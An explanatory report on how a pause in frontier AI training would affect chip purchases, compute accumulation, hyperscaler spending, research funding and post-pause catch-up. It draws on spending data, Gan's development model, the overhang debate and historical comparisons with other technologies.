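# How a pause on frontier AI would affect chip investment, research funding and recruitment

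## What a pause would stop, and how chips, money and people reach AI

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to the training of AI systems above a stated level. Governments may impose it or developers may agree to it, for a fixed or indefinite period. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model, and inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users. Both need large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Most proposals cover only training and leave open what would happen to the chips, and to the money and people now flowing into the industry.

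If the training of stronger models stopped tomorrow, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have chips free the same day and would have to decide what to run on them. The cloud companies that rent it those chips would probably reconsider their building plans at the next budget round. Chip makers would learn of any change through their orders, and factory owners later still. A student choosing a doctoral subject might react the following year, or not at all. The question is which of these orders, budgets and career choices would change, by how much and after what delay. No one has observed an industry-wide pause on frontier training, so the answers have to come from spending data, modelling and comparisons with other fields.

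### Kinds of pause

Proposals differ in which activity they restrict, whom they bind and how long they last, and each of these matters to someone about to order chips.

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and that laboratories should keep making existing systems safer and more accurate. Their policy requests included tracking large pools of computing capacity, but no limit on making or buying chips. A laboratory that complied could have kept its chips, ordered more, and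 used them all to serve customers.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is more modest. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, for example by limiting the compute that companies use for research. The signatories, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter binds nobody, so it can change chip orders only by changing what investors expect governments to do later.

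In August the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, set out four rules that the US government could impose in *How to pace the US frontier*. The first would require companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. That would leave no compute for training, which amounts to a pause, and any chip without a customer would have to sit idle. The group regards the rule as a stopgap that needs little preparation. It concedes two weaknesses: companies might generate training data sooner for later use, and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

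The second rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for research on capabilities. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication would discourage companies from hiding capability research in the safety share, because they would pay for all of it and their competitors would benefit. The third rule, an alternative to the second, would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The fourth caps risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

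None of these rules caps the number of chips a company may own. The second allows capability research to grow only if other uses grow too. If the split is 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety work and 5 percent for capability research, a company that wants one more unit of compute for capability research must run 20 more units in total, including 14 for customers and five for safety work. Whether it would buy those 20 units depends mostly on whether the 14 for customers would bring in enough revenue to cover their cost.

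How long a pause can last also depends on which countries it binds. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so a domestic pause could last about a year at most, while an international one could last years and potentially decades. An international halt without preparation might also require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because countries would find it hard to verify quickly how the others were using their chips. Chips that were shut down would earn their owners nothing, whereas under a domestic pause customers would rent the freed chips.

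Open-ended proposals would keep a pause in place until a condition is met, rather than until a set date. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described the signatories in its newsletter as a bipartisan coalition of more than 50,000 people. Investors cannot know how many months to budget for under such a condition. But the prohibition covers systems that do not yet exist, so much of today's training might continue. Two other types are proposed limits on chips themselves and the voluntary pauses of 2026, in which individual laboratories halted some of their own training.

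### From revenue to chip factories

A developer can use its compute to serve customers, to do capability research (including training new models, running experiments and running AI systems that assist the researchers) or to do safety research. Only serving customers brings in revenue directly, although capability research produces the models that the developer will sell next. The AI Futures Project notes that many methods of pacing shrink capability research and so free compute for the other two uses. If customers and safety researchers took up all the freed chips, orders for new ones might hardly change. The lost share of orders is the fraction of new chip orders that would disappear because of a pause, after accounting for other uses of the freed chips.

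Those orders come mainly from hyperscalers, which are companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle that own very large data centres. Some develop frontier models, and several rent capacity to AI developers and ordinary businesses. They pay for data centres and chips in two ways.

Some of the money for AI comes from customers. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that in the third quarter of 2026 Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and that of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. These figures combine training, inference and services unrelated to AI, so they do not show how much of the demand would survive a pause.

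The other is investors' money, and its share has grown. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, by PYMNTS Intelligence, reports that the five hyperscalers spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter. The cash coming in from their businesses fell $31.8 billion short of that sum, and Microsoft was the only one of the five that earned enough to pay for its own purchases. Bonds fill part of the gap. *KI-Anleihen*, an article on the German finance portal aktiencheck.de, reports that the rating agency Fitch counted about $277 billion of bonds from the five in 2026 up to 11 November, compared with about $108 billion in 2025.

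Some of the investors are also suppliers. Another article on that portal, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, lists the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, along with Google and Microsoft, as buyers of $26 billion of shares in Anthropic's stock-market listing. Nvidia also provides $105 billion in credit support for an Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A pause that lowered the value of AI developers would therefore hurt some chip makers both as sellers and as financiers.

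The next link is the chip order. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of it, and smaller AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other enterprises for the remaining $47.5 billion. Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. TSMC runs the chip factories, known as fabs, while Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply memory, and other companies do the packaging. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to such suppliers, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it might give them prepayments or other financial help to expand faster. The fab owners order production machines from equipment makers such as ASML. A drop in AI revenue would reach equipment makers only after passing through all these contracts.

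AI developers pay researchers out of revenue and investors' money, and the researchers need compute for their experiments. A pause could therefore leave salaries untouched but still take away part of the work that drew people to the field. It would affect universities and public research funders less directly, because grants and doctoral places follow their own schedules.

### Spending in 2026 and 2027

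Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and factories. The four largest spenders have given guidance for 2026 that adds up to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of company announcements. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, their combined guidance was roughly $640 billion. Fitzgerald puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion. The Financial Times, cited by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, puts it at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier.

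The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Analysts have published forecasts, but they do not all count the same companies. The investment bank Jefferies gives the market consensus for the four companies, according to the Chinese finance portal 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Fitch adds Oracle. The rating agency Moody's also adds the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The market researcher TrendForce includes four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. JPMorgan's forecast, reported in the Greek publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026), covers all AI-related spending. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in a high number, made its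 own forecast in August.

| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance (2026), Jefferies (2027) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740bn | $1.04tn | Fitzgerald; 金融界 |
| Fitch | The same four and Oracle | $772bn | over $1tn | *KI-Anleihen* |
| Moody's | The same five and CoreWeave | about $800bn | over $1tn | Key4biz |
| Nvidia | Five largest hyperscalers | not given | about $1.3tn | *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* |
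| TrendForce | Five US and four Chinese companies | $957bn | over $1.5tn | Telecompaper |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital expenditure | not given | $1.4tn | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |

On a like-for-like basis, the four companies' spending would rise by a little over 40 percent. Their totals also include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and even the cloud business has many customers who do not use AI.

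Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars of spending is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Others think spending could level off or fall for reasons unrelated to a pause. Christopher Wood of Jefferies believes the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least enter a mid-cycle correction, and JPMorgan expects spending to level off after 2027. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. So if investment fell after a pause began in 2027, the timing alone would not prove that the pause had caused the fall.

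### Stock, production and new capacity

Disagreements about chip supply during a pause often turn on which quantity people have in mind. The stock is all the AI chips in working order at a given moment. Production is the number that factories add in a year. Investment in new capacity pays for fabs and machines that will raise production in later years. The stock changes by a simple rule:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + production − chips retired

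In an invented example, the stock of chips is 100 units, with 50 produced and 10 retired each year. If a pause cut production by 40 percent, to 30, the stock would still grow to 120 in the first year. It would shrink only if production fell below 10. If the pause stopped all investment in new fabs but left existing ones running, production would stay at 50 and the stock would reach 140. A pause could therefore damage investment while the stock of chips kept growing, at least for some years. Chips are retired slowly enough for this to matter. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years.

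The size of the stock also affects compute overhang, which is how much developers could quickly scale up training once the rules allow it. Suppose developers used 20 of the 100 units for frontier training before the pause, and the stock stands at 160 when it ends. If they again use a fifth of the stock for training, they have 32 units, 1.6 times as many as before. If they can use half, they have 80 units, four times as many. The overhang therefore depends both on how many chips exist and on how readily developers can take them back from other uses. Idle chips are available at once, but chips that serve paying customers may be committed under contracts.

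This is why the AI Futures Project worries more about long international agreements than about a short domestic halt. It calls compute left unused for capability research "dry tinder", because it could allow very fast progress if an agreement broke down. Its scenario *AI 2040* includes a scheme of mutually assured compute destruction for that case. The group considers such a scheme less important for a domestic rule, which would last only a limited time anyway.

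## The view that chip supply keeps growing during a pause

A pause on training would remove one use of AI chips and leave the others. Factories would keep making chips, builders would keep working on unfinished data centres, and businesses would keep paying to use existing models. People who hold this view conclude that the stock of chips would keep growing throughout the pause. When it ended, developers could train with far more compute than before, and AI might advance within months as far as it would otherwise have advanced in years.

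### Why orders might continue

The argument starts with customers' willingness to keep paying for AI. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 percent expected to raise it over the next year. The executives were not asked about a pause, and some were presumably counting on better models. But under an inference-only rule like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, developers could keep selling their existing models, and the revenue would help pay for more chips.

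Buyers are also still waiting for capacity. Microsoft expected capital spending of $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. According to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), the company said its plans had not changed and that outside cloud providers had delivered some capacity late. If customers are waiting for chips, those freed by a pause would go to them first, and new orders would fall only after that demand had been met.

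Many chips also belong to companies that a pause on frontier training would hardly affect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, writes that "there is a lot of AI compute that top frontier labs are not using". People who hold this view also argue that engineering difficulty and limited factory capacity slow chip progress more than a lack of demand does. If so, chip makers could lose some demand and still release better chips at nearly the same rate.

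The AI Futures Project's "dry tinder" warning is that this accumulation of chips could make an international agreement end in a very fast takeoff. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to outperforming human experts in general. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports the same worry and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 working paper, lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The concern is mostly that a society moving through several generations of AI in a few months would have little time to learn from the weaker systems before the stronger ones arrive.

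Chips are only part of what could accumulate. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an online essay, distinguishes overhangs in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. A developer might be able to spend much more on a training run than before, buy better chips with the money, and use better algorithms on those chips. The essay argues that, if advanced AI is near, pausing only software improvements could greatly raise the maximum speed of a later takeoff, because developers would start it with enough compute to run more automated researchers at once. In reply, critics have searched the history of other technologies for similar leaps, and have doubted that investors would keep paying for chips.

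### Gan's model

Gan's November 2026 paper gives the most explicit mathematical account of how growing compute affects a developer that starts late. He models one developer that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. He measures the time from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, following a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

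The developer's compute after t months is

K(t) = K0 e^(Gt)

where K0 is the compute at the start and G is the monthly growth rate. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so G is about 0.116 and compute quadruples in a year. Capability then rises at a speed that depends on two things:

research speed = productivity of the current model × √(compute used for capability research)

Because of the square root, a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The other factor represents AI that helps build its successors. Gan assumes that by the end of the period, research goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

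Now suppose the developer normally uses a share x0 of its compute for capability research and starts τ months late. It has e^(Gτ) times as much compute as it would have had at the original start. To do exactly the research it had planned, it needs only the share

x0 e^(−Gτ)

Gan calls this the replay identity. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute at the original start date and would have used 50 for capability research. If it starts a year later, it has 400 units, and the 50 it needs are one eighth of the total. Six months into the original programme, it would have had 200 units and used 100. Six months into the delayed programme, it has 800 units and again needs 100, still one eighth. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late and has seven eighths of its compute left for other things.

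The pace of research after the pause depends on whether anyone holds the developer to using one eighth of its compute for capability research. If it goes back to using half, it resumes with four times the research compute it started with, and so at twice the speed. Gan's equations then imply that the work takes about 11 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause would delay the end of the period by only about five months. The overhang argument predicts this leap, but the leap is smaller than the growth in chips alone would suggest, because research speed rises with the square root of compute.

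Gan is more interested in using the spare compute for safety. Under one policy he studies, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then repeats the normal development path with one eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety research. He puts the chance of catastrophe under this policy at 8 percent, on a cautious assumption about how productive safety research is, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The growth in compute that makes one eighth enough for development would also let a less careful developer move quickly after a pause.

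The policy does not rely entirely on that growth. Gan considers a simplified version where all the danger comes from operating models. If compute doubles every six months, the policy needs 3.3 percent more safety productivity than the minimum that any policy would need. If compute does not grow, it needs 17 percent more.

None of this is evidence that compute would grow during a pause. Gan assumes it grows at the same rate whatever rule the government imposes, and he lists this as a limitation. The assumption is demanding in his main example, where customers receive no services until month 30 while the developer's compute grows to 32 times its original size. Investors or a government would have to pay for all this growth while the developer sold nothing. A cheaper version is enough if safety research is more productive, but it still leaves customers without service for seven and a half months.

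Gan's growth rate may also be too high for chip supply. He calls it illustrative, and it matches a historical trend he cites, in which the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That trend measures the size of training runs, which developers can increase by buying chips, but also by taking chips from other work or by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the current growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year, but growth in the computing power of AI chips sold at only 2.5-fold.

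A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, the same rate as compute in Gan's scenario. But Epoch AI also points out that the top developers may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which total chip production would limit their growth more directly. Total production is therefore the better guide to compute growth during a pause of several years.

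### Spending and price-performance

Chip production, measured in compute, can grow for two reasons. Buyers can spend more, or each dollar can buy more computing, which is called price-performance. The two multiply:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

During a pause, investors could cut spending on chips within a few quarters. Chip price-performance would probably respond more slowly, because next year's chips are already designed.

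Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It calculates this by dividing the combined peak performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Forecasts of a pause's effects would therefore differ greatly depending on which of these two periods they were based on.

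If compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, spending must be growing about 68 percent a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip purchases are broadly consistent with this. They add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a rise of 63 percent. The latest figures for capital expenditure show even faster growth. Fitzgerald puts spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026 at 84 percent above the year before. PYMNTS Intelligence, which adds Oracle, reports that the quarterly total more than doubled.

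Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of chip spending because it also includes land and buildings. Microsoft's total rose by about 30 percent over the year, while the share spent on short-lived assets such as chips rose from 50 to about 75 percent, 聯合新聞網 reports. Spending on those assets therefore almost doubled.

Even without a pause, it is uncertain how long spending can keep growing at this rate. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported by Finance.ua. SpaceX, however, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Growth in the computing power of chips sold has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but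 they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a transition between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Two details of the price-performance estimate favour the overhang view. First, Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips and so misses later discounts. Nvidia's margins are relatively high, so it could cut prices if a pause weakened demand, and the same budget would then buy more compute than the trend predicts. Second, the estimate counts peak operations and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. On a measure that includes them, the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A developer's capacity to run thousands of AI research agents after a pause could therefore improve more than raw compute suggests.

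The figures also overstate the computing power in use, because they include chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Software and the links between chips can keep real performance well below the peak.

### Compute after pauses of three lengths

The table gives a rough estimate, based on these rates, of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of a pause as a multiple of the stock at its start. It covers three cases: spending keeps growing at 68 percent a year, spending stays at its level when the pause begins, or purchases stop immediately. All three assume that price-performance improves by 49 percent a year and that owners retire chips after six years, the useful life that Alphabet gives for its servers.

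| Chip purchases during the pause | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 1.6 | 6.3 | 98 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.5 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Purchases stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If spending keeps growing, the stock simply multiplies by 2.5 each year. If it stays flat, the compute bought each year still grows by 49 percent, because the chips improve. Before retirements, the stock after T years is then

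1 + 2.30 × (1.49^T − 1)

The factor 2.30 is ln 2.5 / ln 1.49. It is based on the simplifying assumption that sales grew 2.5-fold every year before the pause, which means 60 percent of the chips are less than a year old when the pause begins. The other 40 percent reach the age of six during a five-year pause, so the stock falls to 0.6 of its initial size if nobody buys more chips. Owners who could not buy replacements would probably keep their old chips for longer than six years.

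At least for compute, whether a pause would slow investment matters little if the pause is short and a great deal if it is long. Over six months, the stock of compute would grow to 1.6 times its starting size if spending kept growing and 1.5 times if spending stayed flat. After five years, the stock would be more than six times as large with growing spending as with flat spending.

The 98-fold figure is implausible as a forecast because spending would have to grow about 13-fold in five years. At that rate, the annual capital expenditure of the four largest spenders would rise from about $730 billion to nearly $10 trillion. The 15-fold figure deserves more attention because it requires no growth in spending. If investors kept buying chips at the old rate and chips kept improving, the world would have 15 times as much compute after a five-year pause. To prevent this accumulation, a pause would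 have to cut purchases deeply or slow the improvement of chips.

Gan's research equation can be used to convert these multiples into development times. The calculation assumes that a developer's compute follows the table during the pause and then quadruples yearly again, and that the developer returns to its old research share. After a two-year pause, the development that takes 18 months at full speed would take about 9.5 months if spending had kept growing, 11.5 if it had stayed flat, and 18 if purchases had stopped. After a five-year pause, it would take roughly 3, 7 and 21 months respectively. These estimates leave out any better algorithms that researchers find during the pause, which would shorten all of these times.

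Even with a larger stock of chips at the end of a pause, AI could remain behind where it would have been without one. At the current trend of fivefold growth a year, training runs would use 25 times as much compute after two years without a pause. After a two-year pause with growing spending, a developer that used the same fraction of the world's chips for the same length of time could train with 6.3 times as much compute as before. To reach 25 times, it would need a larger fraction of the chips or a longer run. People worry about the overhang because developers could make up much of the delayed progress in a few months, when everyone else had expected to have years to adjust.

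Some versions of the argument use much larger numbers. A participant in an online forum claimed that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. The figure comes from a reported fourfold gain between two successive Nvidia gaming cards, multiplied over three generations (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

At Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year, a billion dollars would buy only 3.3 times as much computing power after three years, with a confidence interval from about 2.5 to 4.6. Even if price-performance doubled every year, as it roughly did after mid-2024, the factor would be eight. At the average rate, it would take more than ten years to reach 64. The longer record is consistent with this. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. The participant mistook an improvement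 in single cards between generations for an annual improvement in how much computing power a dollar buys.

The same participant then multiplied by another 64, assuming that algorithms would improve as fast as hardware, and by eight, assuming that the largest budgets would double each year, to reach a factor of about 32,000. With the measured rate for hardware and the same assumption about budgets, the compute for the largest training run would grow about 26-fold in three years. That is still a large jump for developers to make all at once, but most of it comes from the assumption that budgets would grow during a pause, which is the point in dispute.

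### Whether catching up adds risk

Gan finds that a faster restart need not be more dangerous, although holders of the overhang view usually assume it is. He divides the danger of losing control of AI into two parts. The first comes from operating a model of a given capability and adds up with every month of use. The second adds up with each step in capability, because each step means moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

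A pause adds months of exposure to the developer's current AI model. Afterwards the developer has more compute, so it moves through the later capability levels faster and spends fewer months with each of the more dangerous models. It still takes every step in capability, so in Gan's model the danger from the steps stays the same. The pause therefore lowers total risk if it reduces later exposure by more than it adds during the wait.

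To isolate the effect of compute, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the period, but the faster takeoff afterwards subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of only 5 to 10 percent. Whether a pause raises or lowers the risk depends less on this figure than on when the pause begins and how steeply the danger rises with capability. The early models in the scenario are fairly safe, but a pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the total risk because the developer is by then waiting with a dangerous model. If every model were equally dangerous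 to operate, a pause in which nobody learned anything would always add risk.

Gan's result also requires that the danger of taking steps rises only in proportion to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast then faces twice the danger per month for half as many months, so the total is unchanged. But if doubling the speed made each month four times as dangerous, perhaps because nobody had time to test one model before training the next, the total danger from the steps would double. That increase could outweigh the exposure avoided by moving faster. Gan identifies this case with the overhang worry but does not estimate how likely it is.

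## The view that a pause would cut investment and slow chip supply

The overhang argument assumes that companies would keep buying chips while developers are barred from training stronger models. Critics doubt this because companies buy AI chips for the returns they expect over several years, and part of those returns depends on models that do not exist yet. A credible pause would delay or remove that part. Chip orders would then fall, followed by investment in factories and chip design, and eventually by hiring. Developers would end the pause with some extra compute, but far less than recent trends suggest.

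### Why chip orders could fall

A pause could make chips a bad investment even if frontier training uses only a modest share of them. Suppose a chip costs $30,000. The buyer expects to earn $27,000 from running today's models over the chip's life, plus $10,000 from the extra customers that better models will attract. The buyer makes $7,000 if the better models arrive, but loses $3,000 if a pause prevents them.

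Chips also last for years, so orders depend more on how fast the use of AI is growing than on how much people use it. Economists call this the accelerator effect. In the earlier example, the world has 100 units of chips, produces 50 a year and retires 10, so owners add 40 a year to meet growing demand. If a pause convinces them that demand will level off, they need only the 10 replacements, and orders drop by 80 percent even though every existing chip stays in use. If the pause also frees 20 units from frontier training, owners could skip replacements for two years. The effect is much weaker if customers' demand keeps growing. If it grows by 40 units a year, customers would absorb the 20 freed units in six months, and orders would then return to 50.

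The online essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) extends the argument beyond chips. Progress at the frontier also requires algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as software for large training runs and teams of skilled people in one place. The author expects a pause to reduce demand for nearly all of these. Companies would spend less on chip design, new factories, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work lost to the pause also has to happen in sequence, so extra chips could not replace it. The author would find a sudden leap less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others advanced at their usual speed.

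Much of the author's confidence comes from the chip shortage of 2023, the year the essay was written. The author takes chip makers' failure to meet demand during a boom as a sign that they expand cautiously, and they might be more cautious still if their largest customers suddenly needed fewer chips. When the forum participant predicted a 64-fold gain in compute per dollar, the author replied that Nvidia must plan around expected demand, and asked whether laboratories would really keep raising their spending through a ten-year pause. A reader offered two other explanations for the shortage: factories take time to build however much money is available, and Nvidia, with little competition, could profit from selling fewer chips at higher prices.

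The chip shortage has continued since the debate ended. In February 2026 the head of Google AI Studio guessed that the gap between compute supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). But the shortage is now weaker evidence of caution about investing, because Nvidia has made large commitments to its suppliers.

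Other readers doubted that the damage would come quickly. One expected existing commitments to sustain hardware research for a few years, and robotics to create new demand for chips even without better AI. The same reader thought people would stop entering the field only if the pause lasted five years or more and the world expected it to continue.

The two sides partly have different kinds of pause in mind. A halt to all AI research would remove most reasons to invest, but a cap on the largest training runs would leave smaller-scale research untouched and might attract some investment. As another reader pointed out, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would lose part of their lead during the pause, so newcomers would have a better chance of competing with them afterwards.

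### Catching up or resuming at the old rate

How much lost investment matters depends on what happens once developers can train again. Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple possibilities in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post for a research group that studies how AI might develop. Developers might return to where they would have been without the pause. Or they might resume at their old rate from where they stopped, and so stay behind by the full length of the pause. The possibilities between these can be expressed as

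final delay = (1 − c) × length of the pause

where c is 1 if developers catch up completely and 0 if they merely resume. Stein-Perlman thinks the answer lies somewhere in between but does not know where. In Gan's model, where compute keeps quadrupling every year, a 12-month pause delays development by about five months, so c is about 0.6.

Stein-Perlman suggests narrowing the range by asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute is what matters, and developers could catch up quickly by buying more of it. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need better algorithms and experience from earlier training runs. He expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and a pause would take away that practice.

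A pause would also weaken several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. They also attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and help with research. Stein-Perlman therefore considers full catch-up even less realistic. A pause on training alone would leave some of these effects in place, because developers could still earn money and collect data from their existing models. But frightening capabilities may lead companies or governments to hold AI back, and a pause would delay that reaction too.

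A leap also requires the restriction to end suddenly. That could happen if the law expires, a court strikes it down or a government lifts it for fear that a rival is ahead. Stein-Perlman suggests avoiding a sudden end by gradually raising the permitted amount of training compute, or by replacing the limit with safety audits of training runs.

Developers could do some catching up after a pause without leaving safety researchers less time. Researchers may learn most from the models that developers build shortly before AI surpasses humans. According to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an overhang does most harm if developers use it up in much less time than this last stretch of development would otherwise have taken. The author expects the stretch to last perhaps a couple of years, so the harm would be greatest if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

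Whether they could do so depends on investment during the pause. By the earlier estimates for a two-year pause, an 18-month stretch would be about six and a half months shorter if chip spending had stayed flat, and no shorter if chip purchases had stopped.

### The search for overhang in other technologies

If pauses usually drive away investment, other technologies should rarely have leapt forward when a pause ended. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such leaps in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) and summarized his answer as "No." A qualifying case needed a clear trend, then a pause with an external cause such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back to the trend because an input had improved during the pause. For AI, that input would be chips. He excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties.

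He went through several hundred graphs from two collections. One was a database of 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time. The other contained 21 case studies of technological progress. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. It made no significant progress from 1939, when industry turned to war production, until 1963. Then it rose sharply within two years because car builders had begun to use jet engines, but it did not quite reach its earlier trend and soon stalled again. Jet engines had improved during the pause because aircraft needed them, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market. AI developers, by contrast, are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so Heninger expects a pause on AI to slow chip progress as well. This contrast is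 weaker if the pause leaves most demand for AI chips in place.

Progress in two other technologies slowed and then picked up, but the causes were technical. Progress in optical cables paused because the fourth generation required three design changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Progress in particle accelerators slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up again with the next design.

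American Prohibition (1920 to 1933) was a true ban that ended. Manufacturing methods improved during the ban, so alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper when it was lifted. Heninger found no usable price data to test this. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price, but changed habits could also explain the lower consumption.

Heninger also compares AI with nuclear power. The cost of building American reactors fell in the 1960s and then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If costs instead fell to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now, reactors would be about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects. But Heninger fits that trend to four years of data, and he concedes that it probably would not have lasted.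 One reader saw nuclear power as an example of overhang, because engineers have developed better reactors that few companies have built. Since the industry has also lost workers and suppliers, this reader would expect growth to be slow at first and faster once the industry had replaced them. Under the investment argument, AI would have a similarly delayed and partial catch-up.

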